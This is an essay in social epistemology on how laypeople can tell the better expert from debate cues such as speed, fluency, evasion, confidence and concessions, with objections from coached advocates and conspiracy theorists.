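Mizrahi, a philosopher who studies appeals to expert opinion, argues that these appeals are weak even when experts do not disagree, because an expert's judgment that something is true does not make it much more probable. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites empirical evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance. It adds that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so freedom from bias cannot be the reason to trust them.

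If this were true of the field, 80% would be much too high. Suppose the better expert were right in only 55% of disputes. The listener could still be 75% sure that Reyes was the better expert, but the probability that he was right would be 52.5%, so she would have learned almost nothing from the debate about the question she cares about.

However, the evidence is about judgments under uncertainty, and experts do better at some tasks than others. Astronomers can predict eclipses more than a century ahead. The objection is most serious for forecasts and other judgments that experts cannot easily check, and experts are also likely to disagree on these.

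Experts may also have interests that affect their conclusions without reducing their knowledge. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published research on new cancer drugs and found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. These percentages do not show which reports were wrong, and companies may have been better at choosing promising drugs to study. But if sponsorship did influence the conclusions, a company's researcher could know more about a drug than anyone else, answer every objection to it, and still be mistaken about whether it works. Listeners who have identified the better arguer should therefore also consider who funds that person.

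### Where the listener gets her ratio

The listener needs some reason to think that the likelihood ratio is greater than 1. Without such a reason, she is not justified in treating Reyes's performance as evidence of his expertise, even if it is evidence. Goldman similarly requires a novice who counts concurring experts to be justified in believing that their opinions are at least partly independent.

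Sceptics deny that she could meet such a condition. According to Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin*, they hold that people without a scientific background lack the basic capacity to judge between conflicting expert testimonies, and so can never justifiably reach a conclusion about them. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) also argues that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts. He is replying to Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, who hold that someone has expert authority only if the public regards them as an expert.

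The sceptics are right that a novice cannot find the ratio by studying debates in the field, because she cannot tell who the better expert was in each one. But she does not need a precise figure, and she can look for evidence elsewhere. Most people have heard disputes whose answers they learned later, such as one between two mechanics over why a car would not start. If the mechanic who could answer every objection usually turned out to know more about cars, that is some reason to expect the same of doctors and geologists.

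How good a reason it is depends on how similar the disputes are. The driver understood most of what the mechanics said, and she found out who was right when one of them repaired the car. Grove understood less of what his doctors said, and he had to choose before he could find out.

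## Quick replies, full answers and evasions as signs of knowledge

When two experts, Reyes and Holt, debate, some parts of Reyes's performance are better evidence than others that he knows more than Holt. He may reply at once or after a pause, speak smoothly or haltingly, answer all of an objection or only part of it, and admit or deny that Holt has a point. Psychologists have tested several of these cues, but most of their experiments measured how listeners react, not whether those reactions are justified.

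### Speed

Goldman counts speed as a possible sign of expertise. If Reyes answers Holt's evidence promptly, he has probably seen it before and worked out a reply. Holt may have less command of the material if he is slower to answer Reyes. But Goldman calls such signs "far more tenuous" than rebuttals. A speaker can answer quickly just by having something ready to say.

Knowledge can also slow a speaker down. A salesman can say at once that a drug is safe, while a pharmacologist may have to think about the dose and the patient's age and other medications. Speakers may also be slow for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as being tired or using a second language.

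Listeners tend to judge speakers as less sincere when they pause before answering. Ziano and Wang (2020), in *Slow Lies*, reported fourteen experiments with 7,565 people, mostly American and British members of the public. In one, 1,133 people heard recordings of actors saying they had liked a friend's cake or had not stolen money from an employer. The researchers inserted silences of up to ten seconds before the answers, so the words and tone of voice stayed the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, listeners rated the speaker's sincerity 0.41 points lower after a two-second pause than after none, and 0.83 points lower after a five-second pause. A ten-second pause lowered ratings hardly any further.

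In another of the experiments, 562 people watched actors play suspects in a theft. Viewers judged the suspect guilty 40% of the time when the denial was immediate and 73% of the time when it came after about five seconds. Average sincerity ratings differed by slightly more than one standard deviation (d = 1.08), a large effect in psychology. In a similar experiment with 567 people, asking viewers to disregard speed reduced guilty judgments of the slow suspects only from 75% to 60%.

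These listeners were judging honesty, and in a dispute between two experts both may sincerely believe what they say. The questions were also very simple. Ziano and Wang chose them partly because people expect complicated answers to take longer, and one of their experiments suggests that listeners do allow for this. In it, 800 people read about John, who denies a crime either at once or after ten seconds. When he was accused of stealing candy earlier that day, the pause lowered his average sincerity rating from 4.65 to 3.03. When the alleged theft was ten years old, readers apparently thought he was trying to remember, and the pause lowered the rating only from 4.07 to 3.61, a difference small enough to be chance.

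A listener who can tell that a question is hard may forgive an expert for pausing, but a novice often can't tell. For example, "Did the treated patients live longer?" seems to need only a yes or no, but an honest answer may depend on which trial, which patients and how many years.

### Smooth delivery

Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, played students a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, which deals with how people tell a signal from background noise. The same instructor recorded it twice with the same script and slides. In one version the instructor spoke calmly and confidently, and in the other stumbled, said "um" a lot and sometimes trailed off. The first experiment compared 70 students who had not known the theory before.

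The students who heard the smooth version thought the instructor more knowledgeable (d = 0.72), although the instructor knew just as much in both versions. The effects on their ratings of organisation, preparedness and effectiveness were larger (d = 1.14 to 1.26), so they may have partly discounted the delivery when they judged knowledge. They did not learn more. The two groups scored 66% and 65% on a multiple-choice test straight after the lecture, and two further experiments, with the test ten minutes or a day later, found no consistent difference either. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) likewise found that fluency in online lectures did not affect learning but could bias students' ratings of their instructors.

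These results show that listeners treat fluency as a sign of knowledge, but not that they are usually wrong to do so. Carpenter and colleagues had one person speak in both ways, which removed any connection between fluency and knowledge that exists in ordinary life. If people who know a subject usually speak about it more smoothly, a listener who relies on fluency will be right more often than not, but will go wrong when a speaker has become fluent in some other way.

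In a 1973 study by Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, an actor named Michael Fox lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. According to *Significance*, a statistics magazine, he borrowed phrases from a *Scientific American* article and mixed them with allusions to unrelated subjects. His listeners, psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference, asked him many questions and were satisfied with his replies. They also gave him excellent ratings, and none of them suspected the hoax.

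The "Dr Fox" study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The forum post *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists three audiences of 11, 11 and 33 people, all of whom received the same lecture. No group heard a real game theorist, so we can't tell whether one would have scored much higher. The ratings may also have reflected how entertaining the lecturer was. Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). Their students also rated the lecture highly but did not believe they had learned anything from it, so at least some listeners can enjoy a performance without mistaking it for instruction.

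Fox also had an easy audience, since his questioners were educated but presumably few of them knew any game theory. An opponent who did could have asked him to work through a simple two-player game on the blackboard. His case is therefore good evidence that an ignorant speaker can satisfy novices who question him, but not that he could get through an exchange with an expert.

Students can also misjudge how much a real expert has taught them. Deslauriers et al. (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active instruction with the same content and handouts. The lecture students learned less but felt they had learned more. Deslauriers et al. compared teaching methods and did not vary fluency itself, so the effort of active work may explain the difference. Still, the result lends some support to Grundmann's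 doubt that laypeople can recognise experts by their teaching.

### Whether the reply answers the point

A reply can be quick and smooth and still miss the point. Suppose Holt says a bridge has cracks at three joints, and the cracks grew by a millimetre last year. Reyes could reply that the cracks are only in the paint, and that they seem to have grown because the inspectors changed their measuring device. If true, this would answer both of Holt's claims. He could instead say that most bridges of this age have some cracks, which ignores the growth. Or he could say that the bridge passed a load test when it opened, which answers a different question. The listener can tell these replies apart without knowing any engineering, as long as she remembers what Holt said.

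A speaker who doesn't know the subject will find the full reply hardest to give. He has to understand both parts of the objection and invent an answer to each, and Holt may catch him if he invents badly. But an expert may have a good reason not to answer a question as asked, because sometimes the question rests on a mistake. If a patient asks which of two vitamins will cure her cold, a good doctor will tell her that neither will.

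Listeners can forget what a speaker was asked, as Rogers and Norton found in *The Artful Dodger* (2011), which reports four experiments with a scripted political debate. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute video in which one speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version. Some viewers heard him asked about health care, and others heard him asked about illegal drugs. All then picked his question from a list of four. When his answer matched the question, 85% picked correctly, compared with 45% when it didn't. Of those who had heard the question about drugs, 40% thought it had been about health care.

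The topic of the answer was easy to recognize. When 48 other people read the answer and chose the question it best fitted, 94% chose health care. Debate viewers who heard him evade the question were more likely to remember it if the researchers had told them to check whether the speakers answered their questions. Of these viewers, 69% remembered the question, compared with 39% of those given no particular instruction and 25% of those told to attend to how much they liked the speakers.

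This tests memory, so viewers who noticed the evasion but then forgot the question would count as having missed it. But guessing alone would produce 25% correct answers, and Rogers and Norton think people notice even fewer evasions in everyday life, where nobody gives them a list to choose from.

An evasion seems to do a speaker little harm if he stays close to the subject. In Rogers and Norton's second experiment, 243 people heard a speaker give the same answer about health care after a question about health care, illegal drugs or the War on Terror. They rated how honest, capable, likeable and trustworthy he was on a scale from 1 to 6. His average rating was 3.46 when the question was about health care, 3.28 when it was about drugs, and 2.75 when it was about terrorism. The difference between the first two scores may be due to chance.

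The third experiment compared the effects of answering the question and speaking fluently. The speaker either answered a question about health care fluently, gave the same answer with pauses and "um"s, or fluently gave that answer to a question about drugs. The 275 viewers rated him 3.31, 2.78 and 3.24 respectively, so he did better by fluently evading the question than by answering it haltingly. The score combines four ratings, so it doesn't show how much of this difference came from judgments of his capability and how much from liking him. Even so, the result should worry a listener who wants to find the better expert.

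Listeners can detect evasions more easily if they keep the question in view. In their last experiment, with 288 people, Rogers and Norton left the question on the screen while the speaker talked. The share of viewers who could identify the question he had evaded rose from 39% to 88%. A listener can get much the same help by writing the question down. In a debate between experts, the opponent may also remind her of the question by pointing out that the speaker hasn't answered it.

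Technical evasions are harder to notice, even with the question in view. Suppose someone asks whether a screening test for cancer saves lives, and an expert replies that patients whose cancer the test finds survive longer after diagnosis. The reply sounds direct but doesn't answer the question. A man who would die of cancer at 70 might learn of it at 67 without the test and at 63 with it, so he would survive seven years after diagnosis instead of three but still die at 70. A novice who could easily tell health care from illegal drugs may not notice that survival after diagnosis differs from lives saved. She would need the other expert to explain the difference.

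### Confidence

A confident speaker can be inaccurate. Suppose Reyes and Holt each make ten claims, and each is right about seven. Reyes is certain of all ten, while Holt is certain of six, all of them true, and unsure of the other four, one of which is true. Holt's confidence helps a listener decide which of his claims to believe, but Reyes's does not. A speaker whose confidence matches his accuracy is well calibrated. If he is 90% confident of each of a hundred claims, about ninety of them should be true.

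A listener who has just met two experts doesn't know how well calibrated either is. She may simply believe the more confident one, and the lecture experiments are some evidence that people do this. Carpenter and colleagues' instructor sounded confident in the smooth version and uncertain in the halting one, so confidence may explain part of the difference in how knowledgeable the instructor seemed.

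Her trust should change sharply if she catches a confident speaker in an error. Suppose she is 90% sure that when Reyes says he is certain, he is right 99% of the time. Otherwise, she thinks, he is right only 70% of the time. One of his certain claims then turns out to be false. The chance of this was 1% on the first hypothesis and 30% on the second, so her odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the first become

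9 × 0.01 : 1 × 0.30 = 0.09 : 0.30,

which is a probability of about 23%. A single error should take her from being nearly sure of his calibration to thinking it unlikely. If Reyes had said that he was only 70% sure, the same error would have told her much less, because she would expect about three such claims in ten to be false.

This is how far her trust should fall, but real listeners may react more or less strongly. She also has to notice the error, and during a debate she can usually catch only errors about exoteric matters, such as Lund's claim that 2019 was a very dry year. A speaker who is careful with public facts and sounds certain only about things she can't check therefore runs little risk of losing her trust.

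### Conceding a point

A listener who only counts rebuttals will underrate an expert who honestly concedes points. If Holt raises ten objections and three are sound, an honest Reyes will rebut seven, while a bluffer would dispute all ten. Yet Reyes needs to know more than the bluffer, because he has to tell which objections are sound.

A concession also gives the listener information about the subject. If two experts who disagree about the quarry both accept that some water gets through the clay, she has a good reason to believe it, even though she can't check it herself. She may not know how much it matters, but she can ask both of them. If the conceded point is central to Reyes's case, she should be less confident in his conclusion, even if she admires his honesty.

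Speakers also concede points to be polite, because they have no answer, or to seem fair by giving up something minor. A vague admission such as "I could be wrong, of course" is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. Reyes gives stronger evidence if he says that nobody has measured the flow of water below forty metres, and that he can't say whether the quarry affects the deepest wells. To say this truthfully, he has to know what other researchers have measured, and Holt can contradict him if somebody has taken those measurements.

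People seem more willing to believe a slow answer if the speaker had a reason not to give it. Ziano and Wang asked 588 people to imagine that their best friend had tasted a cake they had made and said, either immediately or after fifteen seconds, that it was really good or really bad. The delay lowered the average sincerity rating of the praise from 6.01 to 4.84, but that of the criticism only from 6.21 to 5.78. In a further experiment with 804 people, delay also had less effect when the speaker admitted guilt.

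An expert who admits a weakness in his own case may get the same benefit, but these experiments concern honesty in everyday scenes, not expertise. A listener could believe that Reyes is being honest and still conclude that he knows less than Holt, because Reyes conceded and Holt didn't. Grove chose radiation despite his oncologist's admission about surgery, but he had his own charts to rely on.

### How cheaply a speaker can fake each sign

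The less a cue costs to produce without knowledge, the less it should move the listener. This table starts with the cheapest.

| Cue | What a speaker without knowledge needs | What makes it harder for him |
|---|---|---|
| A general admission of doubt | Only the words | Asking him what exactly is uncertain |
| Confident, smooth delivery | Practice in speaking, or a script | Very little, since the same manner suits any subject |
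| A quick reply | A few stock answers | Questions that he could not foresee |
| A reply on the right topic | Enough vocabulary to recognise the topic | Keeping the exact question in view |
| A precise statement of what nobody knows | Good notes on the existing research | An opponent who knows the research |
| A reply to every part of an unexpected objection | Enough understanding to invent something that fits | An opponent who can expose the invention and ask again |

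The experiments support the top rows of this order better than the bottom ones. Carpenter and colleagues' instructor could switch between the two ways of speaking, and Fox impressed his audience without knowing game theory. None of these researchers asked a speaker without knowledge of the subject to answer an expert's objections in full, so the last two rows are inferred from what such a speaker would have to know or invent.

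How hard it is to fake fluency also depends on the setting, because people can pay for help. Goldman cites Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide to expertise where there is a lucrative market for it. Brewer thinks such a market existed in the days of the sophists, the paid teachers of ancient Greece, and exists today in legal systems where each side presents its own case. A patient who asks her doctor an unexpected question can therefore give a fluent answer a little more weight than she would give one from a company spokesman who has rehearsed for a television debate.

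## The objection that debating skill can be had without knowledge

A company that sends a spokesman to a television debate can first hire a coach for him. The coach can teach him a reply to each likely objection without teaching him much science. If this happens often, a layperson who sees the spokesman win learns little about what he knows. Several philosophers have raised this objection to Goldman's inference from performance to expertise. With its premises spelled out, the argument is:

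1. A speaker's performance depends on his rhetorical skill and preparation as well as his knowledge.
2. He can buy or practise the skill and preparation without acquiring the knowledge.
3. The side with the weaker case has more reason to buy them, because its evidence will not persuade people by itself.
4. A novice who watches the exchange cannot tell how much of a good performance comes from knowledge.
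5. So when experts disagree in public, the better performance may be no evidence of greater expertise.

Goldman accepts the first premise, and the actor who lectured on game theory is some evidence for the second. The third is the least secure. A company with a safe drug also loses sales if its spokesman stammers, so it too has reason to pay for coaching. But coaching may be worth more to a company with a dangerous drug. Suppose coaching raised the share of viewers persuaded from 80% to 90% for the safe drug and from 20% to 50% for the dangerous one. The company with the dangerous drug would gain three times as many viewers for the same fee. If coaching instead added ten points for each company, the one with the dangerous drug would have no extra reason to buy it.

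The third premise is most plausible when only one side's income depends on winning over the public, as when a manufacturer's representative debates a university researcher.

### What a coach can supply

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero describes what he calls strategic expertise contexts, where the expert and the layperson both know that the expert knows far more, and their interests differ enough to give the layperson some reason for doubt. For example, a mechanic who recommends a repair also earns money from it. Guerrero thinks that a layperson in such a context should put little trust in how well somebody argues, because people train witnesses, salespeople and political candidates to look well prepared. By assumption, the layperson isn't following the technical content, so a coach doesn't have to teach any. He can train a speaker to respond confidently to every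 objection, even those the speaker can't really answer. Guerrero sees virtually no limit to how well this can work.

That is probably too pessimistic. When Lund answered a point about gaps in the clay by saying how many people the quarry employed, the villager could tell that he had changed the subject. A coach therefore has to supply replies that at least sound relevant, and somebody has to know enough to write them. But the speaker doesn't have to be that person, since a company can pay a scientist to help the coach.

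A speaker will also learn something about the subject while he prepares, and on some definitions this could make him an expert. According to Grundmann, the philosopher David Coady defines an expert as someone with more true beliefs about a subject than most people have, and rejects Goldman's further requirement of a substantial body of truths. A spokesman who has read about vaccines for a month might be an expert by Coady's definition but not by Goldman's. But calling both speakers experts doesn't help a novice who wants to know which of them knows more.

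Guerrero distinguishes who has more expertise from whether a speaker believes what he says. A novice may identify the better expert, but that expert may be saying only what a company pays him to say.

### Levy's argument that novices would need expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, draws on Guerrero and reaches a more sweeping conclusion. He grants that a novice can use dialectical superiority to distinguish speakers who are familiar with an issue and argue well from those who know little about it or argue badly. But the first group contains both genuine experts and people who argue for whichever industry pays them. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He gives no data for this, but a weaker claim would support his argument. If prepared advocates beat better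 experts in half of their debates, a listener would have no reason to side with the winner of such a debate.

Levy also argues that a novice would need expertise to use the cue well. He starts from epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field relies on his own assessment of the evidence to decide a question in another. Someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve, for example, is usually not competent to judge whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs. Philosophers who write about trespassing treat such judgments as unreliable. A novice who decides between two experts is also judging a matter outside her competence, and she isn't an expert in anything relevant. Levy concludes that her judgment is at least as unreliable as the trespasser's, and that the way she reached it is a defeater for it.

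The comparison fairly describes a novice who weighs the two experts' evidence herself. Goldman's novice is instead trying to draw a conclusion about the speakers. A juror can similarly find out that a witness has poor eyesight without judging who committed the crime. Levy answers that judging who argued better is not like testing eyesight, because a listener who doesn't understand the issues will simply respond to rhetorical skill.

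Grundmann presents a similar difficulty as a dilemma. A novice can observe how readily a speaker raises and answers objections, but a quack may do this as readily as an expert, or more so. If she counts only good objections and correct answers, her count will be a reliable sign of expertise, but she may have to be an expert herself to make it. Grundmann therefore doubts that performance deserves any substantial weight.

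A listener can check whether each reply, if true, would answer the objection. A speaker who lacks knowledge can sometimes pass this check too, so its value depends on how often that happens.

### The calculation with trained advocates

In the earlier calculation, Reyes won a one-sided exchange with probability 0.30 if he was the better expert and 0.10 if he was not, which gave a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose that half of all less expert speakers are trained advocates, who produce such a win with probability 0.50. The average for less expert speakers becomes

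0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30,

which is the same as for better experts. The ratio falls to 1, and the listener should be exactly as unsure after the debate as she was before it. If all less expert speakers are trained advocates, the ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, and a one-sided win should lower her confidence that the winner is the better expert from 50% to 37.5%.

The table gives the results for other shares. For the last column, the better expert is again right 80% of the time.

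| Share of less expert speakers who are trained advocates | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the winner is the better expert | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 75% | 65% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 68% | 61% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 0.6 | 37.5% | 42.5% |

This model assumes that only less expert speakers have training. In the last row, winning therefore counts against Reyes, because it suggests that he is trained. In reality, some better experts also have training, and accounting for them would raise the ratio.

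In another respect the calculation overstates the cue's reliability. It assumes that the better expert has a 0.30 chance of a one-sided win even against a trained opponent, who will seldom run out of replies. If that chance were only 0.10 against trained opponents, his average would fall to 0.20 when half of his opponents had training. The ratio would then be 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67, so a one-sided winner would more often be the lesser expert.

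A sponsor can get the same advantage by selecting speakers, without coaching anybody. Suppose that one in twenty of the less expert speakers has a gift for debate and wins one-sidedly 50% of the time, while the others do so 10% of the time. If organisers pick speakers at random, the average for less expert speakers is 12% and the ratio is 2.5. If a sponsor with a weak case holds auditions and always sends one of the gifted speakers, the ratio falls to 0.6.

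### Setting mere skill aside

Goldman can reply that he excluded mere debating skill from dialectical superiority, so a coached speaker who only sounds better does not have it. This protects his definition, but the listener still has to judge from the performance whether a speaker has dialectical superiority or only debating skill. Guerrero mentions the exclusion and still objects, because a coach can teach a speaker to produce the signs the listener would use to decide.

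A layperson can reduce the influence of debating skill by reading a transcript, which leaves out a speaker's voice and how quickly he answered. If his advantage disappears on paper, it probably came from his delivery. But the transcript will still contain any replies that a coach wrote for him, and they read the same whether or not he could have thought of them himself.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, make the related complaint that Goldman and the philosophers who followed him assume novices are competent and unbiased. A listener who already dislikes Holt may see evasion in an answer she would have accepted from Reyes. Johnny Brennan tried to deal with such problems in a 2020 paper whose title expresses "reserved" optimism about novices. As Levy describes the proposal, novices should examine how they assess experts so that they learn to choose better. For example,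 the listener could ask herself whether she would have accepted Holt's answer if Reyes had given it.

This should make her a fairer judge, but she still won't know which speaker had a coach. If less expert speakers win debates as often as more expert ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a win gives even an unbiased listener no evidence about who the better expert is.

Levy thinks Brennan underestimates the problem, and discusses one of Brennan's examples, the physicist William Happer, who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan considers Happer an epistemic trespasser and asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy points out that climate science draws on physics, so being a physicist does not settle whether Happer is trespassing. A novice could examine her own thinking very carefully and still not know where the boundaries of climate science lie.

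### When both speakers have training

Levy's own exception, the expert who is also a skilled debater, suggests another reply. If Reyes and Holt are equally skilled debaters, neither can win by skill alone, and any remaining difference might come from knowledge. Suppose training makes one-sided exchanges rarer because both speakers now have an answer to most objections. If the better expert wins one-sidedly in 15% of debates and the lesser expert in 5%, the likelihood ratio is still 3, but the listener sees such a result only half as often as before.

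However, training can also hide the difference in knowledge. If coaches prepare Reyes and Holt so thoroughly that the figures become 6% and 5%, the ratio is only 1.2. Equal training removes the unfair advantage, but the cue remains useful only if knowledge still helps a fully coached speaker. The listener also has to find out whether the two are equally skilled, which equal hours of coaching don't guarantee, because some people have more talent for debate.

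### Signs that cost more to produce without knowledge

Some parts of a performance are harder for the advocate to fake. A sign of expertise can remain informative if it is harder or more expensive to produce without knowledge than with it. A trained voice is no evidence of knowledge, because voice lessons, however expensive, cost an expert as much as they cost an advocate.

Suppose an expert needs two days to prepare replies to the most common objections in his field, because he has met most of them before, and an advocate needs forty. If a good performance is worth ten days' work to each of them, only the expert will prepare, so the speaker with good replies is probably the expert. If it is worth a year's work, both will prepare, and the listener can't tell them apart by their replies. Good replies therefore help identify the expert only when performing well is worth more than two days'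 work but less than forty. This is consistent with Brewer's warning about places with a lucrative market for demeanour, since large rewards make imitation worthwhile even when it takes a lot of work.

Unscripted follow-up questions can quickly increase how much the advocate has to prepare. If each answer could lead to any of five further questions, a coach who wants to cover one opening question and three rounds of follow-ups has to write 156 answers (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). An expert doesn't need a script, because he can work out his answers from what he knows.

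But the advocate has to do this work only if he needs real answers. Guerrero's coach would tell him to say something confident each time, which is as easy for the hundredth question as for the first. So the questions should be ones where somebody can recognise a bad answer. The villager could ask Marsh and Lund how far the water in her well will rise if the quarry stops its pumps for a week while the dairy draws water as usual. Each would have to commit to an answer, and she could then measure the rise. She could also ask one of them to explain how two of his earlier answers fit together, which is difficult for a speaker who took them from different pages of a script.

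Surprise can work against the expert as well. In *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, Harris (2024) imagines a scientist debating someone who believes the Earth is flat. The scientist has a limited number of well-known arguments, and his opponent can prepare a plausible reply to each. The opponent can also invent as many unsound arguments as he likes, so the scientist will probably meet some unexpected ones and may struggle to answer them in time. Harris suggests that in debates, dialectical superiority is often a sign that the winner's arguments are unsound. This case is extreme because one speaker has no sound arguments, whereas a surgeon and a radiation oncologist who disagree will usually both have some evidence. Still, an advocate who can choose the surprises has an advantage over an expert who has to be accurate. A neutral chair who puts the same unexpected questions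 to both speakers would remove much of that advantage.

Harris notes that people who argue on blogs or social media can use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to produce credible-looking arguments. Someone who has a day to write each reply can get help with every follow-up, so their answers are weaker evidence of their own knowledge than answers they give on the spot.

Good follow-up questions could make a debate a better guide to who the better expert is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better expert gets through three rounds of them without contradicting himself or missing the point in 60% of debates, and a trained advocate in 20%. The likelihood ratio for getting through is then 3. Even if every less expert speaker is a trained advocate, so that the ratio for a one-sided win is 0.6, the two results together have a ratio of 1.8, assuming they are independent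 given who the better expert is. The probability that a winner who also gets through the follow-ups is the better expert would then be 64%. The benefit disappears if advocates handle unexpected questions as well as experts do.

Guerrero also discusses experts who make credible commitments, such as the Chinese airline officials who had to make sure that their computers could handle the year 2000 and who were in the air when the year began. Boarding was far more dangerous for an official who was bluffing than for one who knew that the systems were sound. But an official who mistakenly believed they were sound would have boarded too. Such a commitment is therefore better evidence of honesty than of knowledge, though anyone who has to make one has a strong reason to check his facts first.

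### How much of the objection survives

The objection defeats the cue only where many of the less expert speakers have been trained in debate or selected for their skill at it. A patient who consults two specialists has usually chosen them by reputation or on another doctor's referral, and neither specialist expects to debate the other. If only one of them can answer the other's objections, the possibility of coaching gives her little reason to ignore that.

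Guerrero would reply that doctors, lawyers and mechanics have interests of their own. He suspects that people are in strategic contexts often, and perhaps most of the time, though he acknowledges there are no good data on this. But having a conflict of interest is different from being trained to argue. A mechanic who wants to sell new brakes has a reason to exaggerate, but probably nobody has prepared him to debate another mechanic. He may have had years of practice at persuading customers, so he differs from a trained debater only in degree.

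The objection is much stronger in public controversies, where interested parties often choose the speakers. The listener may not be able to identify the advocates by who paid them, either. Levy mentions that the tobacco industry funded research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and he thinks it takes expertise to see how this money was corrupting. The listener may find it easier to learn how the organisers chose the speakers. If she trusts a broadcaster to invite researchers rather than lobbyists, she can assume that few speakers are trained advocates and give some weight to how they argue. This fits Levy's view that people use cues like Goldman's to extend trust they already have. But if her trust in the broadcaster is misplaced, watching the debate more closely will not correct the mistake.

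Guerrero proposes a public database of experts, with their credentials and records, from which courts, political bodies and news programmes could draw speakers at random. Some of these speakers would still be naturally persuasive or have taken lessons, but a sponsor could no longer hold auditions and send the best talker. In the example of the gifted debaters, this change would raise the ratio from 0.6 back to 2.5.

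Without such a system, a listener can still try to find out which speakers had coaching. If a lobby group's coached speaker beats a university researcher who had no coaching, the result should barely change her view of who is the better expert. A one-sided win for the researcher would be rarer and much better evidence. If he won that way in 10% of debates when he was the better expert and in 1% when he was not, the likelihood ratio would be 10.

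## Conspiracy theories with an answer to every objection

A man who has spent ten years on the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center can often out-argue a structural engineer who has never looked into it. He has heard her objections many times and has a reply to each. When he asks her about claims she has never heard of, such as the alleged use of nano-thermite, a fine metallic powder that burns hot enough to cut steel, she can only say that she doesn't know. A novice who counts rebuttals will think the theorist has clearly won.

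The conspiracy theorist is a harder case for Goldman's inference than the coached spokesman. He usually believes what he says, and often nobody pays him, so a listener who asks about his funding will find nothing wrong. He also doesn't need a script, so unexpected questions that might expose a spokesman give him a chance to show how much he has read.

The forum post *Conspiracy theorists aren't ignorant* describes this imbalance from the perspective of someone who accepts that the Earth is round, but thinks that most people who believe it is flat probably know more than he does about how scientists show its shape. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, because people who believe the Earth is round hardly ever have to defend the idea.

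### Three objections to the demolition theory

*Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (Napolitano 2021) discusses the theory that government officials had the Twin Towers demolished on 11 September 2001. In its detailed form, the theory says that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel, and that someone had secretly planted nano-thermite on the beams. The engineer can answer, without any special study, that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. She can then raise objections of her own.

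She says that investigators found too little explosive residue at the site, and the theorist replies that they lied or that the media misreported their findings. She says there is no evidence that anyone carried large amounts of explosives into the towers in the days before the attack, and he replies that someone is hiding the evidence or that the plotters brought the explosives in gradually over a long time. She points out that most of the world's experts think the towers fell because the fires damaged their structure, and he replies that the conspirators deceived or bribed these experts. The first two replies come from Napolitano, and the third comes from her example of a woman who believes that vaccines cause autism and explains away the doctors who disagree.

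A novice can see that each reply is relevant and would answer the objection if true. But the theory began with a few officials, and the replies have added dishonest investigators, a long smuggling operation and a large part of the engineering profession.

### Why the theorist has more to say

Most of what the theorist has learned is about secondary questions, such as who reported what and how critics responded. The engineer knows more about why buildings collapse, but the theorist may steer the debate away from that subject.

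He prefers to talk about facts that the accepted account doesn't explain. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, calls these errant data. Keeley's main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Early news reports said that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms (BATF) had received a warning, and none of its employees were in the building when the bomb went off. The accepted account left both facts unexplained. Other errant data would contradict the accepted account if they were true. For example, Timothy McVeigh, later convicted of the bombing, had driven away in a car without licence plates, which seemed too careless for someone able to plan such an attack.

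Keeley replies that even the best possible theory shouldn't fit all the available data, because some of the data are false. If witnesses, officials and reporters make 400 statements about an event and 5% of them are mistaken, a true account won't fit about twenty of them. The conspiracy theorist can memorize all twenty and raise them in a live debate faster than anyone could answer. The engineer may not have heard of any of them. Her ignorance of them is therefore weak evidence against her account, though it looks bad to an audience.

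Conspiracy theories have errant data too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* cites the philosopher Dentith's example that some theories about September 11 cannot explain a video in which Osama bin Laden claims responsibility for the attacks. A novice should compare the errant data on both sides, but she will hear only about the theorist's twenty unless his opponent has also prepared a list.

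### How evidence against a plot becomes part of it

The theorist can answer familiar objections because he has prepared for them. He can also answer new ones by pointing out that people who plot in secret will try to hide what they did. Keeley says that conspiracy theories are the only theories he knows of whose supporters treat evidence against them as evidence in their favour. The more evidence the authorities produce, the more the theorist remarks on how badly they want people to believe the official story.

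Keeley doesn't think this suspicion is always foolish. Physicists can assume that neutrinos, though hard to detect, are not trying to avoid detection, but people who investigated President Nixon couldn't assume the same of him. If they had dropped their theory as soon as the evidence seemed to go against it, they might never have uncovered the Watergate conspiracy.

Keeley objects that the believer has to distrust more and more people. In one theory about the Oklahoma City bombing, the BATF knew of the plot, failed to stop it and covered up its failure. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing, and journalists didn't expose it either, so the believer concludes that the FBI and some journalists are part of the cover-up too. If he continues like this, he will eventually have no source left to justify any of his beliefs about public events.

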